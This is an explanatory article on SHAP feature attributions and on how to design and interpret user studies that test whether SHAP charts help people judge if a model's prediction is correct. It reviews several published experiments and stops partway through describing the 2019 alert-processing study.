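# Do SHAP explanations help people judge whether a prediction is correct? How to design and read the user studies

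## What a SHAP explanation shows and what its users are asked to judge

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. For one case, such as a loan applicant or a hospital patient, it gives each input feature (age, income, blood pressure and so on) a positive or negative number, called its SHAP value. These values add up to the difference between the model's score for that case and its average score. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP as a common form for several older explanation methods. Explanations that give each feature a number for its influence are called feature attributions. Another well-known feature attribution method is LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the original model's behaviour around one case and reports the coefficients.

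Much of the interest in SHAP comes from settings where a person checks the model's output before anyone acts on it, such as a fraud analyst reviewing a suspicious payment or a doctor assessing a patient whom the software has marked as high-risk. The expectation is that someone who can see what drove the score should be better at noticing when it is wrong. Lundberg and Lee start from a similar idea, writing that correctly interpreting a model's output "engenders appropriate user trust". Whether explanations help people in this way is an empirical question, and when Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) tested it in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, they found no significant improvement.

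### Dividing a score among features

The arithmetic comes from cooperative game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how the players in a team could divide a joint payoff when some combinations of players earn more together than their members earn apart. SHAP treats the features as the players and the model's score as the payoff. For a model with $d$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

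$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features, $S$ is any group of features that excludes $i$, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in $S$ are known. The square bracket holds the change in the score when feature $i$ also becomes known. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features of $S$ come before $i$. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is therefore the average change in the score when $i$ becomes known, taken over all possible orderings of the features.

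An invented model estimates the probability that a person earns more than $50,000 a year from two features: A, whether the person has a degree, and B, whether the person works long hours. For someone who has a degree and works long hours, the estimate is 0.30 with neither feature known, 0.50 with only A known, 0.40 with only B known and 0.80 with both known. The features can become known in two orders, A then B or B then A.

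| Order in which the features become known | Change credited to A | Change credited to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| B, then A | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 |

So A receives 0.30 and B receives 0.20. The base value is the starting score with nothing known, 0.30. Adding A's and B's values to it gives the model's score, 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.80.

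The two averages don't show how much of the score comes from the combination of the two features. On its own, the degree raises the score by 0.20 and the long hours raise it by 0.10, which would make 0.60. Having both adds another 0.20, which the Shapley formula splits evenly between them. The ordinary SHAP chart has one bar per feature, so each bar includes half of this joint effect. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) proposed SHAP interaction values, which list the joint effect separately. In this example, they are 0.20 for the degree, 0.10 for the long hours and two entries of 0.10 for the pair.

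Lundberg and Lee justified this formula by proving that, among explanations that add up feature contributions, only Shapley values have three properties at once. The contributions sum to the model's actual output (local accuracy). A missing feature gets a contribution of zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other features are present, its Shapley value does not fall (consistency). All three properties are requirements on how the explanation relates to the model, and neither they nor the formula include the true outcome of the case.

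### What "not known" means in practice

Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP sets $v(S)$ to an average over possible values of the missing features. To get the score with only the degree known, the software keeps the person's degree, fills in the working hours from other people's records and averages the model's scores for these combinations. Suppose a quarter of the other people work long hours, and the model gives degree-holders 0.80 with long hours and 0.40 without. The average is 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.50, the figure in the example. The other people's records are called the background data, and the base value is the model's average score over them. The documentation for SHAP's tree explainer recommends 100 to 1,000 randomly chosen background rows.

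Filling in features independently can create composites that do not exist, such as a fifteen-year-old with thirty years of work experience. The alternative is to average only over cases that are likely given the known features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call the first version interventional and the second conditional, and point out that they agree only when the features are independent. For example, suppose a model uses only feature A and gives a score of 1 to people who have A and 0 to everyone else. Half the population has A, and feature B is an exact copy of A in the data. For someone with both features, the interventional version gives A 0.50 and B 0. The conditional version gives each 0.25, because knowing B is enough to know A. A user would therefore see one bar under the interventional version and two equal bars under the conditional version,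 for the same prediction by the same model.

Sarpong and Commey describe a dispute over whether to prefer the interventional or the conditional version. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum favour the interventional version for almost all purposes because the conditional one mixes up association and causation, while Aas, Jullum and Løland object that the interventional version scores the model on inputs the real data never contain. Researchers can run a user study without settling this dispute, but two studies that both "show SHAP" may show different bars, and Sarpong and Commey's advice to name the version is easy to follow.

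The number of feature groups in the formula doubles with each added feature, so 20 features mean over a million groups. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) describes TreeSHAP, a faster algorithm for models built from decision trees. It goes down each tree once and tracks what proportion of all possible groups would end up in each leaf, instead of trying every group separately. Its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the tree depth, and no longer doubles with each feature.

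The original TreeSHAP algorithm needs no background rows by default. Where a tree splits on a known feature, it follows the branch that the case belongs to. Where the feature is not known, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way, so a 600 to 400 split gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The software can also run the calculation against background rows. Either way, the result is exact for the chosen way of handling unknown features, and the same inputs to the same model always produce the same bars. Methods that sample feature groups give slightly different bars on each run. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that reducing this noise enough on a kidney-disease data set with 333 features would have taken almost two days of processor time.

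### The display

The standard chart for a SHAP explanation is the waterfall plot. According to SHAP's *waterfall plot* documentation page, the chart starts from the base value at the bottom. Each row above it adds one feature's bar, red if the feature raises the score and blue if it lowers it, until the top row reaches the model's score for the case. Grey text beside each feature name gives the feature's value for that case. The chart shows ten rows by default and merges the least important features into one row.

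SHAP bars can be in log-odds or in probabilities. For some popular tree models the software uses log-odds by default, and bars of equal length in log-odds can change the probability by different amounts. A bar of +1 raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but raises 0.90 only to 0.96. The waterfall plots in *Leveraging explainable AI for gut microbiome-based colorectal cancer classification* use probabilities. They start from a base value of 0.53, and the bars for each patient add up from there to that patient's predicted probability of cancer. Study participants will find it hard to weigh the bars against a confidence score (the probability that the model assigns to its own prediction) if the two are in different units.

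Studies adapt the SHAP chart to their purposes. Weerts and colleagues showed all their participants the base value, the confidence score and the person's feature values, and added the SHAP chart in half of the tasks. The chart therefore added only how the difference between the base value and the confidence score divides among the features. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, showed professional fraud analysts only the six most influential features, in red if they pointed towards fraud and green if they pointed away from it. A selection like this is easier to read, but the visible contributions no longer add up to the score.

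### Why this score, is it right, and what now

Someone looking at a SHAP display may want to know why the model gave this score, whether the prediction is right, or what to do about the case. SHAP answers only the first question, but the three are easy to confuse because they all sound like "understanding the prediction".

Suppose the invented income model labels everyone with a score above 0.50 as a high earner. Ana and Ben both have degrees and work long hours, and the model has no other information about them. Ana earns $70,000. Ben, whose degree is in a field that pays badly, earns $35,000. The model gives both a score of 0.80, with the same explanation: base value 0.30, degree +0.30, long hours +0.20. The prediction is right for Ana and wrong for Ben, but both explanations are accurate because they describe how the model arrived at 0.80. A person who sees only these two explanations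 has no grounds for accepting one prediction and rejecting the other.

One version of SHAP would give Ana and Ben different bars. According to its documentation, SHAP's tree explainer can explain the model's loss, a measure of how far the score is from the truth, instead of the score. Developers can use this option to find out which features hurt a model's performance. But it requires the true label of each case, which is what a person checking a live prediction is trying to find out.

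If the model predicts "yes" and the truth is yes, the prediction is a true positive; if the truth is no, it is a false positive. Ana is a true positive and Ben is a false positive. A case for which the model wrongly predicts "no" is a false negative. Weerts and colleagues use the term alert processing for deciding which of the cases a model has flagged as positive are true positives and which are false positives, and give fraud detection and medical diagnosis as examples. False negatives never come up in alert processing, because the model raised no alert for them.

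The right action on a case depends on more than whether the prediction is correct. The online merchant in the study by Amarasinghe and colleagues scores each transaction from 0 to 1,000, approves almost everything below 500 automatically and declines almost everything above 617. Human analysts review mainly the transactions in between, where the model's score is not decisive. About 15% of the transactions in the study's data were fraudulent. An analyst can approve, decline or escalate to a senior colleague. If an analyst approves a fraudulent purchase, the merchant loses the goods, pays the refund and a surcharge, and may attract more fraud. Declining an honest purchase risks the sale and perhaps the customer. Escalation usually leads to the correct decision but takes time. So an analyst who thinks a transaction is probably honest may still be right to escalate it if the amount is large.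 If a study records only the analyst's final action, it is hard to tell whether an explanation changed their judgement of the case or how they weighed the consequences of each action.

### How the bars were supposed to help

The bars are identical for Ana and Ben, so they can help a user tell right predictions from wrong ones only if the user has information that the model lacks. Weerts and colleagues described two ways this could happen.

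One is that users will be more inclined to question a positive prediction if a feature contributes heavily to it and they find that reasoning counter-intuitive. The documentation page for the waterfall plot gives an example of an odd reason. Its model predicts from census data whether a person earns over $50,000, and for one person a capital gain of $2,174 sharply lowers the predicted probability, although most people would expect investment income to raise it.

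The page goes on to show that, in this model, small capital gains go with lower predictions than no capital gains. It doesn't settle the cause, which would take further study of the data and more careful retraining. The pattern may be a fluke of a model trained on 2,000 records, or it may be real but surprising, in which case a user who corrects for it will make the estimate worse. Users can judge predictions this way only if strange reasons are more common among wrong predictions than among right ones, and if they know the subject well enough to recognise which reasons are strange.

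Subtracting a feature's bar from the score does not necessarily give what the model would have predicted without that feature. Suppose a user decides that long hours should not count in Ben's case and subtracts their bar of 0.20 from the score of 0.80. The result is 0.60, but the model's score with only the degree known is 0.50. The two differ because the bar is the average of 0.10 and 0.30, the effects of the long hours in the two orderings. Most people will probably read the bars as separate amounts that can be subtracted, like items on a bill.

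A SHAP explanation may also help by drawing the user's attention, with a large bar, to a feature value that was on the screen but that they had overlooked. The analysts in the fraud study could see billing and shipping addresses, purchased items, the location of the internet connection, the type of device and the history of the account, so they could easily have missed something. Amarasinghe and colleagues expected explanations to help analysts focus on the relevant data and confirm or override the model. But the model has already counted a highlighted feature in its score, so noticing it helps users only if they combine it with their other knowledge and judge the case better than they would by relying on the score. Otherwise they move closer to the model's prediction, whether it is right or wrong.

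These routes tend to have opposite effects, because a counter-intuitive reason for an alert makes a user less likely to agree with the model, while a newly noticed reason makes them more likely to agree. Weerts and colleagues therefore predicted that SHAP would raise accuracy "depending on the reasonableness of the explanation". They also expected it to save time and mental effort, but only for cases with many features, where a chart can direct the user to a few of them. When there are only a few features to begin with, they thought the chart might just add to what the user has to read.

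### Three levels of evaluation

Researchers have to study people to find out whether any of this happens, but much of the research on explanations measures something else. Researchers usually sort the evidence using the three levels in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which differ in who takes part and what they do.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no participants. Researchers compute a formal property that stands in for the quality of an explanation. For example, Lundberg and colleagues compared TreeSHAP with other explanation methods on 21 metrics and found that it performed best overall. In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task, often without special expertise, which keeps costs down and samples large. In application-grounded evaluation, researchers observe the intended users doing all or part of their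 real task.

The typical human-grounded task is forward simulation, in which participants see an input and an explanation and predict what the model will output. Doshi-Velez and Kim say that tests at this level should ideally depend only on the quality of the explanation, "regardless of the correctness of the associated prediction". That makes sense for testing whether people can follow a model, but a good result is little evidence that they can catch its mistakes. A participant who has understood the income model will predict that it labels both Ana and Ben as high earners, and will score full marks without knowing which of them really is one. Doshi-Velez and Kim place better identification of errors under application-grounded evaluation, as one of the end-tasks for judging an explanation.

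Much of the early human evidence for SHAP concerned the model rather than its errors. Lundberg and colleagues asked people how they would assign credit in 12 scenarios built on simple models, and found that explanations based on Shapley values matched the consensus every time. Weerts and colleagues cite results of this kind, along with an earlier forward simulation experiment in which SHAP explanations made people significantly better at predicting the model's output. They accept these results as evidence that people can interpret SHAP, but say it does not follow that SHAP is useful for processing alerts, and the discussion so far supports them.

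Even a faithful explanation may not lead a person to understand the model. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 participants predict the decisions of a simulated classifier from highlighted stretches of a curve. The highlighting resembled a feature attribution, and it overlapped with the stretch that determined the decision by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. ("Correctness" in the title means this overlap, not whether a prediction is true.) Participants were less accurate at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but accuracy fell no further between 70% and 55%, and there was no conclusive difference between 85% and 100%. Even with perfectly faithful highlighting, only some participants predicted well above chance.

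The study by Weerts and colleagues does not fit neatly into the scheme. Its participants judged whether alerts were true or false, which is error identification, but they were mostly students working on public data sets, so Weerts and colleagues call the study human-grounded. Amarasinghe and colleagues argue that results from simplified tasks and stand-in users do not carry over to real use. They ask for the real task, real data, real users and a sound statistical comparison in the same study. These requirements are hard to meet, and their own study had only three analysts. Doshi-Velez and Kim more readily accept cheaper experiments with simplified tasks, provided those tasks keep the essence of the real one, but they list as an open problem which factors a designer must preserve to achieve this.

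## Choosing the task and the comparison conditions

What a user study can show about SHAP depends mostly on the participants' task and on what the comparison group sees instead of the SHAP chart. If the task does not use the true outcome of each case, even excellent results do not show that people recognise wrong predictions. If the comparison group sees no prediction, an improvement in the SHAP group may come entirely from seeing the prediction.

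### Six tasks

Researchers have tested explanations with six main kinds of task. The questions in the table refer to the invented income model, which labels both Ana and Ben as high earners although Ben earns only $35,000.

| Task | Question to the participant | What counts as a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | What will the model predict for Ben? | The model's output |
| Output verification | Does the label "high earner" follow from this explanation? | Whether label and explanation agree |
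| Forced choice between explanations | Which of these two explanations is better? | Usually nothing, since the answer is a preference |
| Picking the better model | Which of these two models will be more accurate on new people? | The models' accuracy on test data |
| Spotting wrong predictions | Is the prediction for Ben right? | Ben's actual income |
| Deciding with AI help | Does Ben earn over $50,000? | Ben's actual income |

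Whether the participant is right depends on the truth about the individual case only in the bottom two rows. Someone doing output verification for Ben would add the two bars to the base value, get 0.80 and confirm the label. That answer is correct for this task even though the prediction is wrong, so a good result on this task shows only that people can read the chart.

A forced-choice task measures which explanation participants like, unless they have a purpose in mind when they choose. If most people prefer a SHAP chart to a LIME chart, a software company has a reason to offer SHAP, but it still doesn't know whether its customers will catch more errors.

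Picking the better model requires people to judge overall accuracy. Someone can correctly prefer a model that is right 80% of the time to one that is right 70% of the time without knowing which of the better model's predictions are wrong. This skill is useful to a developer deciding which model to deploy, but a fraud analyst has only one model and must judge its predictions case by case.

With a yes-or-no outcome, spotting wrong predictions and deciding with AI help are logically the same task, because anyone who says the model is wrong to predict that Ben is a high earner has also said that he is not one. But only the first task requires people to consider the model's output. Someone deciding whether Ben is a high earner can ignore it.

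Results from both tasks can also be misread in the same way. A participant who accepts every prediction from a model that is right 75% of the time will score 75% without judging anything. If that person would have scored 65% alone, the ten-point gain can look like better judgement. To find out whether their judgement improved, researchers have to look separately at what people do when the model is wrong.

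### Forward simulation with Shapley values

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2014), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, ran a forward simulation experiment with Shapley-value explanations three years before Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP. Their participants were 122 computer science students, who worked on two small puzzles with pencil and paper and had eight minutes for each.

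In one puzzle, the students saw seven examples, each with a cricket's length, the humidity, the temperature and the model's prediction of how many times a minute the cricket would chirp. They then had to work out the model's predictions for four new crickets. In the version with explanations, each example also showed each feature's contribution to the prediction. Length and humidity always contributed zero, so a student could see almost at once that only temperature mattered. One example had a temperature of 21 and a prediction of 120 chirps. One of the new crickets also had a temperature of 21, and the answer was again 120. The other puzzle had the same structure but was about insecticides.

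All groups made smaller errors with explanations. Štrumbelj and Kononenko compared the ranks of the errors, with lower ranks for smaller errors, so that a few wild guesses could not distort the result. Among 52 first-year students who solved one puzzle with explanations and the other without, the average rank on the cricket puzzle was 21.25 with explanations and 30.75 without. On the insecticide puzzle, it was 23.75 with explanations and 28.25 without.

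The explanations always came with the second puzzle, so part of this improvement may be due to practice. Štrumbelj and Kononenko think this unlikely because the tasks were short and simple. A crossover design, in which half the students start with the explanations, would have separated the two effects. Even if none of the improvement was due to practice, the experiment shows only that Shapley values help people work out which features a model uses. The students' scores did not depend on whether a real cricket would chirp 120 times at that temperature, just as scores in the 2026 experiment by Baer and colleagues did not depend on the true class of a curve.

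Anyone who repeats this kind of test with SHAP also has to decide which cases get a chart. Štrumbelj and Kononenko showed feature contributions only for the solved examples. A full SHAP chart for the new cases would have revealed the answer, because the base value and the bars add up to the model's score.

### Results can reverse when people make their own decisions

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations that help people predict a model's output also help them make decisions. Participants saw photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients on each plate. It was right for 75% of the 24 plates. Its explanations were either four photographs of similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

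In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. Buçinca and colleagues call this a proxy task because it stands in for the decision the AI is meant to support. In the other experiment, 102 people judged the plates themselves, 65 of them with the AI's recommendations and explanations.

| | Similar photographs | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
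| Proxy task: share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Proxy task: correct answers | 64% | 64% |
| Own decision: trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Own decision: share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Own decision: correct answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Own decision: correct answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

A designer who relied on the proxy task would conclude that the two explanations work equally well and that people like the photographs better. Asking the people who made their own decisions would lead the designer to choose the ingredient lists, even though those people caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with the lists than with the photographs.

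The experiments differed in more than the question. For example, they had different participants, and those in the proxy task knew the true fat content. Neither explanation resembles a SHAP chart, so the results are not evidence about SHAP itself. But they show that a proxy task can give misleading results, and Buçinca and colleagues obtained the same main findings when they repeated both experiments.

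Buçinca and colleagues think the results reversed because nobody can do the proxy task without studying the explanations, whereas someone judging a meal can glance at the recommendation and move on. This fits a small follow-up in which eleven people judged the plates while thinking aloud and eight preferred the photographs, as in the proxy task. The researchers suspect that having to talk made people examine the explanations more closely. Eleven participants are too few to confirm this, but the possibility is a good reason to hold think-aloud interviews separately from the trials that measure accuracy.

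### Choosing between two Airbnb models

*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) tested whether SHAP helps people pick the better of two models. The 796 participants, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, each completed ten rounds. In each round, they saw one Airbnb listing, two models' price predictions for it, the error of each prediction, and a bar chart for each model showing the features that mattered most. They then chose the model they expected to be more accurate on new listings.

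Dinu and colleagues made one model better than the other by training one on New York listings and one on Los Angeles listings, then testing both in New York. The New York model was more accurate, so choosing it counted as correct. Each participant saw only one kind of chart, which showed SHAP values, the weights of a simple linear model (ridge or lasso regression), or random numbers. The random charts were placebo explanations, which looked like the others but contained no information about the models.

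Dinu and colleagues also varied the data. Some participants saw a "dense" version with 19 numeric features, and others saw a "sparse" version with eight more features, such as room type and how quickly the host replies. The percentages of correct choices were as follows.

| Data | SHAP | Random | Ridge | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 52.6 | 49.5 | 55.1 | 54.1 |
| Sparse | 69.5 | 60.2 | 46.7 | 54.3 |
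| Both | 61.6 | 54.8 | 50.9 | 54.2 |

SHAP came out 6.8 points above the placebo overall, 9.3 points above it on sparse data and 3.1 points above it on dense data.

Random bars probably led to more than 50% correct choices because participants could see the models' errors on the screen. A participant with useless bars could choose the model with the smaller error on the listing shown. That model was the better one for five of the ten dense listings and six of the ten sparse ones, so this rule gives 50% and 60%, very close to the 49.5% and 60.2% that the placebo groups scored. Dinu and colleagues consider this explanation plausible but did not test it. Their instructions had warned participants that the model with the smaller error would not always be the more accurate one.

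So the right baseline for the sparse data is about 60%. SHAP's 69.5% is 19.5 percentage points above a coin toss, but people shown random bars got more than half of that gain. The choice of cases can also change the baseline considerably. With ten listings, the expected score of someone who ignores the bars changes by ten percentage points if the smaller error points the other way on a single listing.

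The remaining 9.3 points may not all be due to SHAP either. On sparse data, the two models behind the SHAP charts scored 0.65 and 0.29 for accuracy, a much wider gap than the 0.61 and 0.46 of the two ridge models, so people with SHAP charts had an easier pair to tell apart. On dense data, the ridge models scored 0.448 and 0.440, which left almost no difference to detect. Dinu and colleagues don't list separate accuracy scores for the models behind the random charts, so it is unclear how fair the comparison between SHAP and the placebo was. A clean placebo test keeps the models, predictions and errors the same and changes only the bars.

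The number of features in the chart, which ranged from 1 to 19, had no detectable effect on people's choices. The listing they saw mattered far more, and Dinu and colleagues found larger differences between listings than between participants. They describe their result only as a measure of whether novices can infer from ranked features which of two models has the better test accuracy. Participants did not have to judge whether a particular price was wrong.

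### The ladder of conditions

To find out what a SHAP chart adds, researchers need to add one thing at a time across conditions. A full design has four conditions, all using the same task and comparable cases. The accuracies in this table are invented.

| Condition | What participants see | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | The features of the case | 62% |
| Prediction | The same, plus the prediction and its confidence score | 72% |
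| SHAP | The same as in the prediction condition, plus the SHAP chart | 74% |
| Placebo | The same as in the prediction condition, plus a chart with meaningless bars | 74% |

A researcher who ran only the data-only and SHAP conditions would report that explained AI improves decisions by 12 points. If they ran only the prediction and SHAP conditions, they would report that SHAP improves decisions by 2 points. Running all four conditions shows that meaningless bars worked as well as SHAP, perhaps because any chart makes people look at the case for longer.

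Lundberg et al. (2018) compared five anaesthesiologists' performance with and without a model's predictions and explanations. The study had no prediction-only condition, so any improvement could have come entirely from the predictions.

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) did include this condition, and it changed the conclusion. The 300 participants, recruited online, each judged 50 cases. Half the participants judged whether people had high incomes, and half judged whether criminal defendants would reoffend. A third of the participants saw only the data, a third also saw the AI's prediction, and a third saw the data, the prediction and an explanation. The explanation was an anchor, an if-then rule that names a few feature values that are enough to produce the prediction.

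In the income task, people who saw predictions with explanations were more accurate than people who saw only the data (p < 0.001, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the conditions did not really differ). But people who saw predictions without explanations were also more accurate than the data-only group (p < 0.01), and the two groups with predictions did not differ significantly (p = 0.28). Alufaisan and colleagues point out that, without the prediction-only group, concluding that the explanations had helped would have been "a reasonable but flawed inference".

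A study can overestimate the benefit of SHAP if its prediction-only condition leaves out the confidence score. Suppose the comparison group sees only the label "high earner", while the SHAP group sees the label and a chart whose bars lead from the base value to 0.80. The chart also shows the SHAP group how far the score is from the threshold of 0.50. If these participants become better at doubting borderline predictions, the score alone might have helped them as much. Showing the confidence score in both conditions removes this difference.

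**No data-only condition.** Without a condition in which people see only the data, researchers may praise an explanation for undoing errors that the AI's prediction caused. If people in the invented study judged 78% of cases correctly on their own, the prediction would have made them less accurate, and SHAP would have recovered only a third of the loss. Comparing people's accuracy with the model's is also worthwhile and needs no extra participants. In the study by Alufaisan and colleagues, only 14 of the 200 people who had AI help were more accurate than the AI on the cases they saw, and 10 of those 14 had no explanation.

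The meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues had no placebo explanation. People who decided for themselves were right 46% of the time without AI, 68% with recommendations, and 74% with recommendations and explanations. The rise from 68% to 74% may well be evidence for explanations, but the statistical test treats 2,016 answers from 84 people as if they were independent, which makes chance differences look more reliable than they are. Without a placebo, we also can't tell whether the content of the explanations helped or whether people just paid more attention to a fuller screen. Trust rose too, from 3.17 to 3.56, and a meaningless chart might have had the same effect.

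If a placebo SHAP chart uses random numbers, its bars will not add up to the difference between the base value and the score, and an attentive participant may notice. Researchers can instead shuffle the real SHAP values among the features of the same case, so that the bars still add up but are attached to the wrong features. Such a chart may make participants' judgments worse, for instance by making a correct prediction look absurd. SHAP could then beat the placebo without being any better than no chart, so a placebo cannot replace the prediction condition. Amarasinghe and colleagues also used placebo explanations with their fraud analysts.

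### Confidence scores against SHAP values

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) provides the most direct early comparison between SHAP and a confidence score. It tests whether either helps people calibrate their trust, that is, rely on a model more when it is likely to be right and less when it is likely to be wrong.

Zhang and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk participants to predict from eight attributes whether a person earned more than $50,000. Because the participants lacked expertise, a column beside each attribute showed how many out of ten people with that value earned more than $50,000. After 20 practice cases, participants judged 40 more, eight from each of five bands of model confidence between 50% and 100%. For each case, they made their own prediction, saw the information from the model, and then chose between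 their prediction and the model's. They earned 5 cents for each correct final answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one. The researchers measured trust mainly by how often participants switched to the model's prediction when it differed from their own.

Asking people for their own prediction first provides an answer based on the data alone for every case, but it may make them think harder than they would at work. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people decide more accurately when they have to commit to an answer before they see the AI's recommendation.

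The first experiment had 72 participants, nine in each of eight conditions. Zhang and colleagues varied whether participants saw the confidence score, shown as a sentence giving how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. They also varied whether participants could see the prediction before relying on it, and whether the model was given the person's marital status, its most important feature. Participants who saw the confidence score switched to the model more often overall (p = 0.035), mainly when it was more likely to be right. Above 80% confidence they switched much more than people without the score, and below 60% they seemed to switch slightly less. People without the score switched about equally often at every confidence level. The interaction between showing the score and the level of confidence was significant (p < 0.001).

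But their final answers were no more accurate. People alone were right in 65% of cases and the model in 75%. Cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people, who were less accurate than the model in every confidence band. People who rejected an uncertain prediction therefore replaced it with a guess that was, on average, slightly worse. Where the model was confident, most people had already reached the same answer, so switching to the model's answer could help in only a few cases. Telling people about marital status when the model lacked it did not significantly change their trust, but removing this feature had lowered the model's accuracy only from 84% to 83%.

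In the second experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the confidence score with a chart of feature contributions. They call the technique the "Shapley method" and cite Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper, so it was SHAP. Orange bars showed attributes that pointed to a high income, blue bars showed those that pointed to a low one, and a light blue bar showed the base value. Zhang and colleagues compared nine new participants, who saw the chart alongside the prediction, with two matching groups of nine from the first experiment.

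| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Switching: confidence score against prediction only | More with the score (p = 0.011) |
| Switching: confidence score against SHAP | More with the score (p < 0.001) |
| Switching: SHAP against prediction only | No significant difference (p = 0.66) |
| Accuracy of final answers, all three groups | No significant difference (p = 0.457) |

People who saw SHAP explanations switched about equally often whether the model's confidence was high or low, as did those who saw only the prediction. If anything, their final answers were slightly less accurate. They could have worked out the model's confidence from the bars, since a prediction is uncertain when the orange and blue bars nearly cancel out. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this was not obvious to people without training in machine learning.

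This is useful evidence that a SHAP chart is a poor substitute for a confidence score, but weaker evidence that SHAP has no effect. Nine people is a very small sample, and they took part in a separate experiment, so Zhang and colleagues had not assigned them at random between SHAP and the other conditions. The study also had no group that saw both the confidence score and the SHAP chart. A company can easily show both, and would want to know whether adding SHAP to the score is worth the screen space.

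### Explanation scope and confidence

In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) analysed combined data from parts of two of their earlier online experiments, one on loan applications with 146 participants and one on job applications with 96. All 242 participants saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and an explanation. Some saw a "local" explanation, which gave each feature's contribution to the prediction (SHAP values in the loan task and something similar in the job task). The others saw what Cau and Spano call a "model-centric" explanation, such as a rule.

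When the AI was right, high confidence nearly tripled the odds that the participant was also right (odds ratio 2.83). A local explanation multiplied those odds by 1.46 compared with a model-centric one (p = 0.030). Accuracy estimated from the statistical model's coefficients was about 49% with a model-centric explanation and 59% with a local one at low confidence, and about 73% and 81% at high confidence. The local explanation helped about as much at both confidence levels.

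These figures are more favourable to SHAP than those of Zhang and colleagues, but their scope is narrower. They cover only correct predictions, so "more accurate" here means "agreed with the AI more often". An explanation that made people accept every prediction would produce the same result. Every participant also had an explanation, so the comparison shows that local explanations did better than rules on these cases, but not that either did better than the confidence score alone. The label "model-centric" also fits the loan task only loosely, because the rules there were anchors, which Alufaisan and colleagues used to explain individual predictions.

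Cau and Spano looked at 133 decisions in which the AI was wrong and had low confidence. The effect of the explanation depended on need for cognition, a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. People who scored low copied the AI's mistakes less often with a local explanation than with a model-centric one, while people who scored high copied them more often (p = 0.041 for the difference between these effects).

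Cau and Spano estimate the change at roughly 28% to 11% for the first group and 17% to 24% for the second. These percentages are hard to reconcile with their own coefficients, which imply copying rates between about 60% and 80% in the job task. The direction of the result is therefore more credible than its size, but even the direction needs replication because there were so few decisions and the p-value was so close to the usual 0.05 threshold. The analysis also leaves out mistakes that the AI made with high confidence, which are the cases where users would most need a warning from something other than the confidence score.

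### When four conditions are too many

Few research groups can recruit enough people for all of these conditions, especially if the participants are professionals. A study with room for only two should compare the prediction and its confidence score with the same screen plus the SHAP chart, because this isolates what the chart contributes. Weerts and colleagues made this comparison in their study of alert processing. A placebo is the most useful third condition, although it matters less if the study finds no benefit from SHAP. Researchers can often get data-only answers from the same participants, either by asking for a first judgement before the prediction appears or by including a separate block of cases without AI. The separate block is safer if committing to an early judgement might change how people use the chart.

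## The 2019 alert-processing experiments, step by step

Weerts and colleagues ran two experiments in which people judged alerts with and without a SHAP chart. Neither showed a significant benefit. The first is fairly strong evidence that the chart made little difference to those participants, but the second does not rule out a large benefit or harm.

Two of the researchers worked at Eindhoven University of Technology and the third at Rabobank, a Dutch bank. They measured accuracy (the share of alerts that a participant correctly sorted into true and false positives), the time spent on each alert, and how much mental effort participants said they used. Their first hypothesis was that SHAP would improve accuracy if the explanation was reasonable. The second and third were that it would reduce time and mental effort, respectively, if the explanation was reasonable and the case had a "sufficiently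 large" number of features. The researchers did not say how large, so someone who still believes that SHAP saves time after a null result can argue that the study used too few features.

The first experiment had 102 participants, all students, and the second had 57, mostly students, for a total of 159. Another 20 students took part in a preliminary test for the second experiment.

### Ten alerts, each seen twice

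The researchers needed a task that was difficult but familiar enough for people to recognise an odd explanation. For the first experiment they chose Adult, a standard machine learning data set of census records. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict from five features whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They computed the SHAP values with TreeSHAP. The 102 participants were undergraduates on an introductory machine learning course.

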